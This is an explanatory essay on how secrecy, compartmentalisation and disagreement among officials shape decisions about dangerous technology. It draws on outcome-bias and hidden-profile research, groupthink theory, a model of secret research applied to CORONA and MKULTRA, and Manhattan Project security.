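# Deciding on risky technology when information is secret and officials disagree

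## What makes decisions hard when information is secret and officials disagree?

Governments and companies sometimes have to decide whether to build, test or release a dangerous technology when nobody involved knows all the relevant facts. Security rules keep some facts from some advisers, and advisers who know different facts often recommend different things. American presidents faced this problem with the atomic and hydrogen bombs, NASA's managers with the space shuttle, and AI companies in 2026 with their most capable models. When such a decision goes wrong, institutions usually respond by changing the procedure, such as by adding a review board, appointing someone to argue the other side, or opening a channel for objections. It is unclear whether these changes lead to better decisions, partly because much of the evidence stays secret.

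An invented case illustrates most of the difficulties. A defence minister has until Friday to decide whether to approve the first flight of a new rocket motor over a bay with villages along the shore. Her safety chief puts the chance of a crash near the villages at 1 in 200 and advises her to go ahead. Her science adviser thinks the chance is nearer 1 in 20 and advises her to wait, because he knows that a valve of the same make cracked in a separate, secret programme. The safety chief has no access to that programme, so the science adviser can't give him the reason. The adviser can tell the minister in private, but she isn't an engineer, and only the safety chief could work out what the cracked valve means for this motor.

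### The vocabulary

The two advisers see different information because of *compartmentalisation*, the practice of dividing secret information so that each person sees only the part that someone has judged necessary for their work. It follows the *need-to-know* rule, which requires a person to have a work-related reason for access as well as a clearance. Barack Obama signed an American version of the rule, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office publishes. The order allows access only with an official finding that the person is eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. The safety chief could hold the highest clearance in the ministry and still not meet the last condition. He would also struggle to argue for access to the valve report because he doesn't know it exists.

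The science adviser may not be free to help him, because under the same order an agency that originates a secret can require others to get its permission before passing it on. An emergency exception covers only imminent threats to life and the defence of the homeland, and a 1 in 20 chance of a crash next week may or may not qualify.

*Internal secrecy* means withholding information from colleagues, superiors or overseers in one's own organisation. Even senior overseers can have their access restricted. American "special access programs" have tighter restrictions than other information at the same level of classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the whole classification system and has a right to examine these programmes. But an agency head may limit that access to the Office's director and one employee or, for the most sensitive programmes,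 to the director alone.

A *decision right* is the formal authority to make or block a decision. The minister has one, while her advisers can only advise. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) describes two ways to bring knowledge and decision rights together: give the decision-maker the knowledge, or give the decision right to someone who already has it. Neither works well for the rocket, because the knowledge is split between two people. The paper singles out decisions that need specialist knowledge from widely separated people as particularly hard, even in ordinary firms, where no law stops the specialists from talking.

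*Recorded dissent* is an objection entered in the official record that does not stop the decision. In Britain's well-developed form of it, the most senior civil servant in a department answers to parliament for its spending and can formally object to a minister's spending decision. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, there are four grounds for objecting: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask for a written direction. The official then carries out the decision, and the minister bears responsibility for it.

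Finally, a *process reform* changes who is informed, who is heard, who reviews or who decides, in order to improve later decisions. One example would be giving safety chiefs routine access to failure reports from secret programmes. Obama's order was also a process reform. The White House presented it as a remedy for over-classification that created a new centre where agencies would review old records together and established, for the first time, the principle that no record may stay classified indefinitely.

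### Facts, acceptable risk and authority

Suppose someone lets the safety chief read the valve report. He checks the part number, agrees that the risk is about 1 in 20, and changes his advice. In that case, the two men's disagreement was about a fact, and sharing the report resolved it.

But he might accept the 1 in 20 and still advise going ahead. Write *p* for the chance of a crash, *H* for the harm a crash would do and *D* for the cost of waiting, with both costs in the same units. If one simply compares expected costs, flying makes sense when

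$$pH < D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{D}{H}.$$

If the science adviser thinks a crash would be 50 times as bad as the delay, his limit is 1 in 50, so he would have flown at 1 in 200 but won't at 1 in 20. If the safety chief thinks a crash would be only ten times as bad, his limit is 1 in 10 and he flies either way. The valve report changes *p* but not *D/H*, which depends on how much danger to the villagers each man will accept for an earlier flight. Part of *H* is a matter of fact, such as how many people live on that shore, and some people would refuse to trade lives against delay at any ratio. But even after the factual questions are answered, no further report can settle how much danger is acceptable.

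The advisers might agree on the risk and on the acceptable limit but disagree about who has the authority to decide. The safety chief may hold that his office clears flights and that a science adviser has no right to block one. Evidence about valves can't settle that dispute, so someone has to point to an existing rule or make a new one.

Pooling information can settle only disagreements about facts, and not always those, because two engineers can read the same report and reach different estimates. Groups can also fail to pool what they know even when nothing forbids it. Researchers study this failure in work on hidden profiles and groupthink. A hidden profile is a group task in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone. Groupthink is Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group's drift toward agreement without testing the alternatives.

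Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials disagree about the facts or about how much risk is acceptable. The safety chief, who hasn't seen the valve report, thinks the risk is 1 in 200. When a colleague wants to stop the flight, the chief is likely to conclude that he is timid, when they actually disagree about the facts. The minister could make the opposite mistake. She might share the report in the hope of agreement and then find that her advisers wanted different things.

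*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. In its simple model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is any good, and each succeeds with some probability. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior approves the subordinate's proposal, since choosing without information could be worse. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

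If a minister masters the file in 30% of cases and her adviser independently masters it in 80%, she makes her own choice in 30% of cases and rubber-stamps his in 56% (0.7 × 0.8). In the remaining 14%, neither has mastered the file and they do nothing. The adviser therefore has the real authority in more than half of cases, even though the minister always holds the right to decide. Anyone who controls what the minister learns can thus control much of what she decides.

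In the model, an informed superior may still reject her subordinate's proposal because the two want different things, so here too full information does not produce agreement. A subordinate whose aims are far enough from his superior's may also tell her less when she has the final say, because she could use the information to overrule him. People can therefore have a motive for internal secrecy other than guarding against spies.

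### Good decisions with bad results

Judging any of these people afterwards requires separating the quality of a decision from its outcome, which is hard to do consistently. Suppose a man is offered either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so he should take it if he wants the most money on average. He will get nothing one time in five, but his decision is just as good when he loses as when he wins. If the chance of winning were only 20%, the gamble would be worth $60 on average and giving up $200 for it would be a poor choice, even though one time in five he would win $300 and look shrewd.

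The 80% version comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, by the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988). They told 40 people the odds, that a fair roulette wheel decided the result, and that the man knew no more than the raters did. The raters scored the quality of his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. When he took the safe $200 instead, the result he would have had from gambling still affected his rating, which was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

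Baron and Hershey found the same thing with medical decisions. In one case they gave students, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve this patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Afterwards, they asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no, but their ratings had shown the bias anyway.

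That experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found a larger gap between ratings of decisions that turned out well and those that turned out badly. The gap was roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. These sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the original students rated both versions of each case and many repeated their earlier answer from memory, whereas the new participants saw only one version. The bias also appeared again among people who said that results shouldn't count, though the estimate for that group is imprecise.

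Results can still be evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the decider knew, but outsiders usually don't, so they can learn something from the result. Baron and Hershey write that if all one knows is that a space shuttle blew up, it is a reasonable first guess that somebody decided badly. How much one can learn from a result depends on how rare the harm is. For example, if a careful ministry approves flights with a 2% risk of a crash and a careless one approves flights with a 10% risk, an outsider might start out thinking he is equally likely to be looking at either. After one safe flight, he should put the chance that the ministry is careful at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%. After one crash, he should put the chance that it is careless at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%. The crash is much stronger evidence than the safe flight, and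 he would need to see a great many flights to tell the two ministries apart by their successes.

Secrecy makes people more likely to judge a decision by its results, because they don't know what the decider knew at the time. Baron and Hershey accept that outsiders may have little other evidence, especially when deciders have reasons to deceive them.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge these decisions. In a 1975 experiment that Baron and Hershey describe, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned how an episode ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to people who didn't know it. After a crash in the bay, it will seem obvious that the valve report should have gone to the safety chief. Jensen and Meckling point out that the one fact that mattered often looks easy to pass on afterwards, but passing on that fact alone would have required knowing in advance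 that it would matter. Without knowing that, someone would have had to send the safety chief a whole archive of failure reports, most of them useless to him.

### Four questions, and why the answers are patchy

Comparing real cases requires answering the same four questions about each: who held the information; who disagreed, and whether they disagreed about facts, acceptable risk or authority; who decided, formally and in practice; and what is known about the result. Keeping the last question separate helps avoid judging the procedure by its outcome. That question is also often the hardest to answer. If the minister waits, for example, nobody will learn whether the motor would have crashed on Friday.

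The records that could answer these questions are released late, by agencies that may have a stake in what they show. Under the order that the Information Security Oversight Office administers, officials can initially classify information for up to 25 years, or longer for the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A historian can request earlier access, but the agency that originated the information decides, and that may well be the agency whose decision the historian wants to study. Officials can also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the combination reveals something new, so an account that connects the facts may stay secret after each is public. The order forbids classifying anything to hide an error or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily check whether officials comply because they would need to see the documents.

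Disagreement is even less well documented. Britain is a favourable case because the government has presumed since 2011 that it will publish directions to overruled officials, according to its page *Ministerial directions*. The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 directions in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. But it also notes that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them in this way. The published directions therefore cover only unresolved disputes and leave out the objections that worked. Older dissent is mostly impossible to trace. Hansard (1999), the official report of parliamentary debates, records that a member of parliament asked how often permanent secretaries had formally objected since 1979. The Prime Minister replied that nobody kept a central record of notes of dissent unless they had led to a direction.

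The presumption that directions will be published also has an exception for confidential matters, and decisions about dangerous technology are most likely to fall under it. According to HM Treasury, the finance ministry, the chairs of two parliamentary committees see the confidential directions, with an explanation of why secrecy is needed and an expected publication date. The government does not tell the public even how many there are. HM Treasury's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) records that a Treasury minister, asked whether the government had issued any since July 2024, replied that it does not publish information on them.

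Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Imagine 100 secret flight approvals. In 30 of them the minister overruled a warning, and in the other 70 nobody objected. Suppose the warnings had no predictive value, so one flight in ten crashes with or without a warning. That gives three crashes after a warning and seven without. Investigators open the files on all ten crashes, and the three with an ignored warning become famous. The files on the other 27 overruled warnings stay secret because those flights did not crash. Someone who reads only the famous inquiries will conclude that ignoring warnings causes crashes, which is false in this example.

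## Why do organisations divide information, and what does it do to group judgement?

Organisations divide secrets mainly because anyone who knows a secret might give it away. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance that it gets out that year is about 1% if 10 people know it and about 63% if 1,000 people do. Compartments also limit how much any one person can give away. If an agency splits its 1,000 people into ten groups that each know a tenth of the programme, somebody will probably still leak, but that person can reveal only a tenth of it.

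*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) describes two kinds of leak that agencies fear. Foreign agents may get inside, as Soviet spies did in the Manhattan Project, and insiders may publish large sets of documents without understanding the harm this could do. An agency that wants to keep a secret from outsiders therefore also keeps it from most of its own staff.

An organisation may also keep a secret from the people whose job is to oversee it. American procurement rules waive full and open competition when disclosing an agency's needs would compromise national security. Intelligence agencies and parts of the military can spend some of their money on research without explaining what it is for. Joseph and Poznansky report that in 2001 a senior official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the office had not actively audited the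 CIA since the early 1960s.

### Why a manager may prefer not to know

Once an agency has rules to protect information from spies, its staff can use those rules for other purposes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may withhold information because he and his superior want different things. Joseph and Poznansky argue that a subordinate can have a reason to withhold information even when they want exactly the same thing, and that the superior may welcome this.

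The model has a researcher and a manager in a government agency. The researcher has an idea for a new device. She can drop it, ask the manager to approve a pilot study, or run the pilot without telling him. The manager then decides whether to deploy the device. Both benefit if the device proves useful. But the pilot brings political harm, such as the disgrace of having wasted public money or experimented on people without their consent, and so does deployment.

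When a manager or a subordinate authorises a step, that person bears the full consequences and the other bears only a fraction of them. The public partly forgives managers in secret agencies for not knowing what their staff did, because it expects those agencies to restrict information. In the Iran-Contra affair, American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. Ronald Reagan avoided some of the worst consequences by saying that his subordinates had acted without his knowledge.

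*q* is the chance that the pilot goes well enough for the manager to deploy the device, and *V* is the device's average value when the pilot goes that well. The full political costs of the pilot and of deployment are *k* and *c*, with a subscript *D* for the manager (the decider) and *R* for the researcher. *x* is the fraction of the cost that falls on the person who didn't take the step.

An idea needs secrecy if the manager would neither deploy the device untested nor approve a pilot, but the researcher would run a pilot on her own. The manager won't deploy the device untested if its average value is less than $c_D$. (The printed version of this condition has $k_D$ instead, but a manager who skips the pilot doesn't pay for it, so $c_D$ is the cost that matters.) He won't approve a pilot if

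$$q(V - c_D) < k_D,$$

because he would pay for the pilot in any case and benefit only if it went well. The researcher will run it in secret if

$$q(V - xc_R) > k_R.$$

She bears the full cost of the pilot but only a fraction of the cost of deployment, because the manager authorises deployment. Joseph and Poznansky call this *cost-passing*.

Suppose the pilot has a 0.3 chance of a promising result, in which case the device is worth 10, and otherwise the device would do harm worth 2. For the manager, deployment costs 4 and research costs 3, and whoever doesn't act bears half the cost. Untested, the device is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 on average, which is less than the deployment cost, so he won't deploy it. If he approves the pilot openly, he can expect 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 3 = −1.2, so he refuses. But if the researcher runs the pilot without asking, he bears only half the research cost and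 can expect 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 0.5 × 3 = 0.3, so he benefits from a pilot he would have forbidden if she had asked.

With these numbers, if the researcher's costs are the same as his, she can expect 0.3 × (10 − 0.5 × 4) − 3 = −0.6 and will drop the idea. She runs the pilot only if her research cost is below 2.4, perhaps because controversy bothers her less than him. A less controversial pilot, however, can lead to secret research even when their costs are identical. The table varies the research cost for both of them and keeps the other numbers the same.

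| Research cost to each | Manager's expected gain if he approves openly | Researcher's expected gain if she acts in secret | Manager's expected gain if she acts in secret | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.05 | She asks and he approves |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | She runs the pilot in secret |
| 3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | Nobody runs a pilot |

When the research cost is 1.5, she prefers to ask, because his approval halves the amount she bears. When it is 2, she doesn't ask, because he would say no.

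Even if the manager could check on his staff at no cost and see everything, he might be better off not looking. In the earlier example, the pilot costs him 3 and the researcher only 2. If he finds it and lets it continue, he becomes responsible for it and expects to lose 1.2, so he has to shut it down and gets nothing. If he never looks, he expects to gain 0.3. He therefore doesn't look, even though he can guess that the researcher is hiding something he would have refused. In a fuller version of the model, only the researcher knows how controversial the pilot is, and the manager has to guess from not having been asked. He still doesn't look, as long as he expects a secret pilot's research cost to be below $q(V-c_D)/x$, or 3.6 with these numbers.

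Whether the manager gains from secret research depends on how far the public excuses ignorance. In Joseph and Poznansky's model, with a research cost of 3, he stops gaining once he bears more than 60% of the cost of things he didn't know about. A legislature could try to push him past that point by requiring managers to monitor their staff. Joseph and Poznansky suggest that Congress hasn't done this because it also wants the inventions, and because managers who have to know more will spread secrets to more people, some of whom may be spies. In their model, a reform strict enough to end secret research ends both the valuable and the shameful projects.

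A manager who looks away also has to trust what the researcher tells him, and she could exaggerate her results to get the device approved. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that he should pick an "unscrupulous patriot", someone who hardly minds controversial research but would mind very much if the agency deployed a bad device. In the example, her full loss from deployment would have to be 8 to his 4. She bears only half of it, so she would then be as reluctant as he is to deploy something that doesn't work. An agency that chooses its researchers this way also gets people who are unlikely to object to the research.

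The only harms in the model are political harms to officials. Harm to the people in an experiment counts only if it might also hurt the researcher or the manager. A pilot that gains the manager 0.3 could therefore be a disaster for everyone else. The model can help explain why agencies do secret research, but it gives no reason to approve of that research.

### What CORONA and MKULTRA are evidence for

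Joseph and Poznansky expect agencies to use secrecy for ideas so new that nobody knows whether they would do good or harm, and for promising ideas that require scandalous research. They predict that managers will reject a larger share of ideas after secret pilots than after open ones. They also expect the ideas managers accept after secret pilots to be more radical, because a manager who starts out sceptical needs very strong results to approve an idea. Their examples are CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to learn how to control minds.

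CORONA began as an Air Force project called WS-117L. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, barred anyone from building a mock-up or experimental vehicle without his specific approval. Congress also received and approved the programme's details. No country had yet put a satellite into orbit, the administration was trying to cut defence spending it considered non-critical, and President Eisenhower was publicly promoting the peaceful use of space. Quarles preferred proven technology and refused to start a serious development programme, though he didn't oppose satellites as such.

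The project's supporters then came up with a plan they called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had cancelled WS-117L in favour of a scientific satellite, and the CIA would covertly restart the project. Joseph and Poznansky take this as a sign that the supporters saw secrecy as a way to get round a cautious manager.

Quarles's refusal fits the model well, but it is harder to show that secrecy then got the satellite built. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and American policymakers changed their minds about how important satellites were and whether they could work. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case for that reason. Officials also relied on oral briefings, so few records survive from the months in which the project restarted. Eisenhower himself apparently approved CORONA in a note on the back of an envelope, so the most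 senior manager knew about it, and secrecy mainly served to hide it from the Soviet Union, Congress and most of the government.

MKULTRA is closer to a case of a researcher hiding things from a manager. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, authorised it in April 1953 because American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had already mastered mind control. He put it under Sidney Gottlieb, a chemist with no background in intelligence, and set aside $300,000 outside the usual financial controls. By one account, Dulles gave the work to the technical staff because other parts of the agency were no longer willing to experiment on humans. Gottlieb's team tested LSD on people without their knowledge, including some whom sex workers had lured to a CIA safe house in San Francisco. According to Joseph and Poznansky, Dulles and most other managers didn't know the worst details and avoided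 chances to find out. Dulles had the agency's book-keepers pay the bills without asking what they were for.

The consequences also fell roughly where the model predicts. Gottlieb had to testify before Congress. Years later, a lawsuit over the drugging could proceed against him but not against Richard Helms, a more senior official who went on to become director, because nobody alleged that Helms had taken part directly.

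But managers knew more than they would in the simple model. After CIA staff secretly gave LSD to Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, he died in a fall from a hotel window. Dulles wrote to Gottlieb criticising him for authorising the drug's use on a man who didn't know he was taking it. In the model, a manager who learns something like this shuts down the part he has seen, but the experiments continued after Dulles had learned one of the programme's most controversial facts. Joseph and Poznansky point out that nobody widened the inquiry to MKULTRA as a whole. That looks like a wish not to know more, but it also looks like what a manager would do if he knew enough and wanted the work to go on.

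Helms also complicates the theory. In May 1953 he called LSD "dynamite" and asked to be told whenever anyone intended to use it. Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge that he knew more than Dulles, but reply that their argument holds as long as some layer of management stays ignorant. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any large secret programme has somebody senior who doesn't know the details.

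It also matters who is excluded from a secret. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has published a 1950 plan, approved by the CIA's director, for interrogation teams that would use drugs and hypnosis. Joseph and Poznansky quote a memo from the same year that recommends taking an early mind-control project straight to the director instead of through the Projects Review Committee, so that as few people as possible would know. CIA staff used secrecy as a reason to bypass the agency's existing review board, so the director knew about the project but the committee did not.

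Gottlieb never explained why he kept details from his managers, and he destroyed the programme's files on Helms's verbal order, so much of the case rests on inference. After nearly a decade, he ended key parts of the programme because he had concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. Joseph and Poznansky see this as the behaviour of a patriot who abandons an idea when the evidence goes against it, but an outside reviewer might have reached the same conclusion much sooner.

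### How groups lose facts that their members know

Secrecy also affects the decisions people make together. Suppose three officials have to choose between testing a weapon now and waiting. All three know the same two facts in favour of testing. Each also knows a different fact in favour of waiting, from a programme the others can't see. The five facts are equally important. Each official knows two facts for testing and one for waiting, so recommends testing. Together, however, they know three facts for waiting and only two for testing.

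This is a hidden profile. The minister will probably find three identical recommendations reassuring, but all three are based on the same two facts. Asking the officials how sure they are wouldn't help her. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* applies the same pattern of evidence to three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty, and shows that giving more weight to confident votes still produces the wrong verdict. The method assumes that the three people judge independently, but they rely on the same evidence.

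If the security rules forbid the officials to mention their separate programmes, they can't discover the mistake. But they may well miss it even if they are free to talk. Suppose each official has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact all three know comes up unless all three fail to mention it, so it has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of coming up. A fact only one knows has a 50% chance. On average, 1.75 facts for testing and 1.5 facts for waiting will come up, so the discussion will tend to support the worse option.

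Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed this explanation and added that people are also more likely to mention facts that support what they already prefer. They tested it on psychology students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four read about three invented candidates for student president and then chose one. Each candidate's full profile had 16 items. The "best" candidate, so called only because other students had rated his qualities more highly, had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. Each of his rivals had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

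In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In the others, each student saw all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Each good point went to one member, so the group could have reconstructed the full profile. The experimenters warned the students that other members might have information they lacked.

The best candidate was the choice of 83% of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion didn't correct the students' first impressions. In one version of the divided condition, the share of students who preferred the best candidate fell from 25% before discussion to 20% afterwards. In another, where the experimenters had arranged for members to disagree about which of the weaker candidates was better, it fell from 21% to 17%.

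Many later studies have found the same thing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that, in their analysis, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. The effect is large whether "eight times" refers to chances or to odds, but its size differs. If fully informed groups succeed 83% of the time, as they did in Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups with a hidden profile would succeed about 10% of the time if the figure refers to chances and about 38% if it refers to odds.

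Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, found that sharing all the facts often isn't enough for people to reach the right decision. They gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact had come out. These people now had all the facts and no group to conform to, but they still hardly ever found the best candidate. They had formed a preference from the partial information and then judged the new facts by whether they supported it. For the three officials, sharing the secret information on the day of the meeting may be too late, because each of them has already made up his mind.

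Groups seem to decide better when their members disagree at the outset, although the evidence is mixed. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best one, and groups whose members began by disagreeing did better. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, but in their experiment it didn't. All seven of their groups that chose the best candidate despite divided information had at least two members who already preferred him. Disagreement may therefore help more when somebody starts out right than when everyone starts out wrong in different ways.

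### Groupthink and its critics

The students in these experiments mostly said what they believed. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, was more interested in people who don't voice their doubts. The writer William H. Whyte had coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, and Janis gave it its current meaning in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He studied American foreign-policy disasters, including the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the Bay of Pigs invasion, and concluded that groupthink was largely to blame.

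Janis thought groupthink occurred only in close-knit groups, but that closeness wasn't enough to cause it, because a close group whose members expect one another to argue can avoid it. Groupthink is more likely when the group also has structural faults, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who announces his opinion early, members from similar backgrounds, or no agreed method for comparing options. Stress adds to the risk, especially when the group faces an outside threat, has recently failed, or sees no morally comfortable choice.

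Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and never question the group's morality. They explain away warnings and think of their opponents as weak, evil or stupid. They keep their own doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves *mindguards*, Janis's term for members who shield the group from information that might disturb its agreement.

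Secrecy makes some of these conditions more likely. A compartment isolates its members from outsiders by design, and a mindguard inside one can keep out an unwelcome expert by saying the expert has no need to know. But compartments can also work against groupthink, because officials who can't discuss a question with each other can't pressure each other, and may arrive at different answers.

Researchers have rarely tested Janis's theory of groupthink, despite its fame. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* describes how textbook writers and the press took up the idea enthusiastically, and examines why there had been so little empirical research on it. Between 1972 and 1998, researchers published fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself. This is partly because the theory lists many causes and symptoms, and it isn't clear how to measure symptoms such as an illusion of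 invulnerability.

Janis's method was also open to outcome bias and hindsight bias, because he knew that each of these decisions had ended badly when he searched the record for symptoms. Showing that the symptoms cause failures would require knowing how often they also appear in groups whose decisions turn out well.

Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in 1993 that groupthink theory rests on assumptions its users rarely state. One is that groups meet mainly to make better decisions. In practice, a minister may call a meeting to share out the blame or win a rival department's support, and a quick agreement may be what she wants. Aldag and Fuller also pointed out that people tend to assume preventing groupthink will improve decisions, an assumption researchers need to test.

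Hidden profiles can also explain some of the events attributed to groupthink. The three officials who recommend testing the weapon agree quickly and unanimously, and they are wrong. Each has drawn a sensible conclusion from the facts he knows, without suppressing a doubt or feeling any pressure, though a historian might well call this groupthink. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. Encouraging doubters to speak up will achieve little if nobody has any doubts, and circulating more documents won't help much if people already know the facts but are afraid to mention them.

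### From students to cleared officials

The hidden-profile experiments were run in laboratories, mostly with students. Stasser and Titus's students were free to tell one another everything they had read. The experiments can therefore show that permission to talk isn't enough to make people pool what they know, but not how much worse groups do when the law forbids members from sharing some of their information.

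Higher stakes might make officials more careful than students, who have little reason to care which imaginary candidate wins. But money, at least, doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members were paid for good decisions and given the same preferences, yet groups still chose the worse option most of the time. Nobody in that experiment could gain by hiding information, whereas officials often can, because they have departments and careers to protect.

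Officials who work together for years may have an advantage over students who have just met. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to find the culprit when everybody had all the clues. When each person had clues that the others lacked, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best. This is some evidence against the idea that closeness harms judgement, although knowing someone is much weaker than the tight loyalty that Janis had in mind. It also suggests that compartments may harm judgement by keeping people from working together and getting to know each other.

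Officials who work with secrets are probably worse placed than students in another respect, because they rarely get an assurance that their evidence is sufficient. They often don't know whether a decisive fact exists, let alone whether somebody in the room has it. In the experiment that *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) reports, groups also had to identify a guilty suspect. Some believed they had enough evidence to do so, and others believed they didn't. When members held different critical clues, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence found the culprit, compared with 35% of the others. The groups that expected to find an answer also spent more of their discussion on the critical clues.

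In hidden-profile experiments, researchers deliberately divide information so that everyone's first impression is wrong. Nobody knows how often that happens in government, and dividing information doesn't always mislead people. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven facts for one option and four for the other. If three people each see three of the seven and two of the four, all of them prefer the right option before anyone speaks. Division misleads people when the facts known to only one person mostly favour the same option. There is some reason to expect this with dangerous technology, because agencies may guard reports of accidents and failed tests more closely than reports of success. Officials from different programmes would then all know the case for going ahead, but each would know a different part of the case against it.

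## How did secrecy shape the decisions on the atomic and hydrogen bombs?

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Most of them didn't know what they were making. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

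General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942 and insisted on a strict need-to-know rule. Rank alone didn't entitle anyone to information, even in Congress. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, his staff applied the rule by splitting up the blueprints of the production plants, spreading orders for raw materials across several suppliers, and giving workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what the plant did.

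The atomic bomb project drew its money from the Army's general engineering budget until it needed at least $600 million for a single year. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues then briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators in June. Only those seven of the 531 members of Congress had been officially told what the money was for. *Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, explains that project leaders feared Congress more than Germany in one respect, because Congress could stop the bomb if it learned about it, by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate, while Germany probably couldn't.

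In February 1945, Congressman Albert Engel threatened to oppose the budget and make public the rumours he had heard unless somebody told him more. Wellerstein writes that Stimson kept him out and Engel gave way. But according to the official history, Engel won the promise of a visit, and in May he and four other congressmen toured the plants in Tennessee. Unlike the project's scientists, he could bargain with his vote on the budget.

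### Los Alamos and the spies

Groves accepted a looser rule at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the policy that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, adopted in June 1943. People could read any document that would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, and nobody regulated conversation. Groves complained that the laboratory's weekly colloquium ranged too widely, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of the other sites' production schedules, although Los Alamos badly needed that information.

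Elsewhere the rule was stricter, and many scientists hated it. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said nobody had realised a uranium bomb was practical because the relevant facts were in different compartments. There is some support for this in Ord, who notes that for two years the Americans didn't consider the kind of uranium bomb that works, until the British explained it to them. But much of that delay came before Groves took charge. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, who headed the American programme, filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. A Soviet spy in London sent Moscow a summary of it that September, so Soviet intelligence may have had the results slightly before the American physicists did.

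Two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Stricter limits on who knew what probably wouldn't have stopped them, or at least not Fuchs, who needed to know the design for his work. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on details of the explosive parts he was helping to make.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. According to the official history, most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, and about a hundred cases involved espionage. Security officers caught spies at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but learned about the spies at Los Alamos only after the war.

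The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design. How much time spying saved the Soviet Union is uncertain. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an online study, cites the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. It also cites Michael Gordin, who doubts that the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously.

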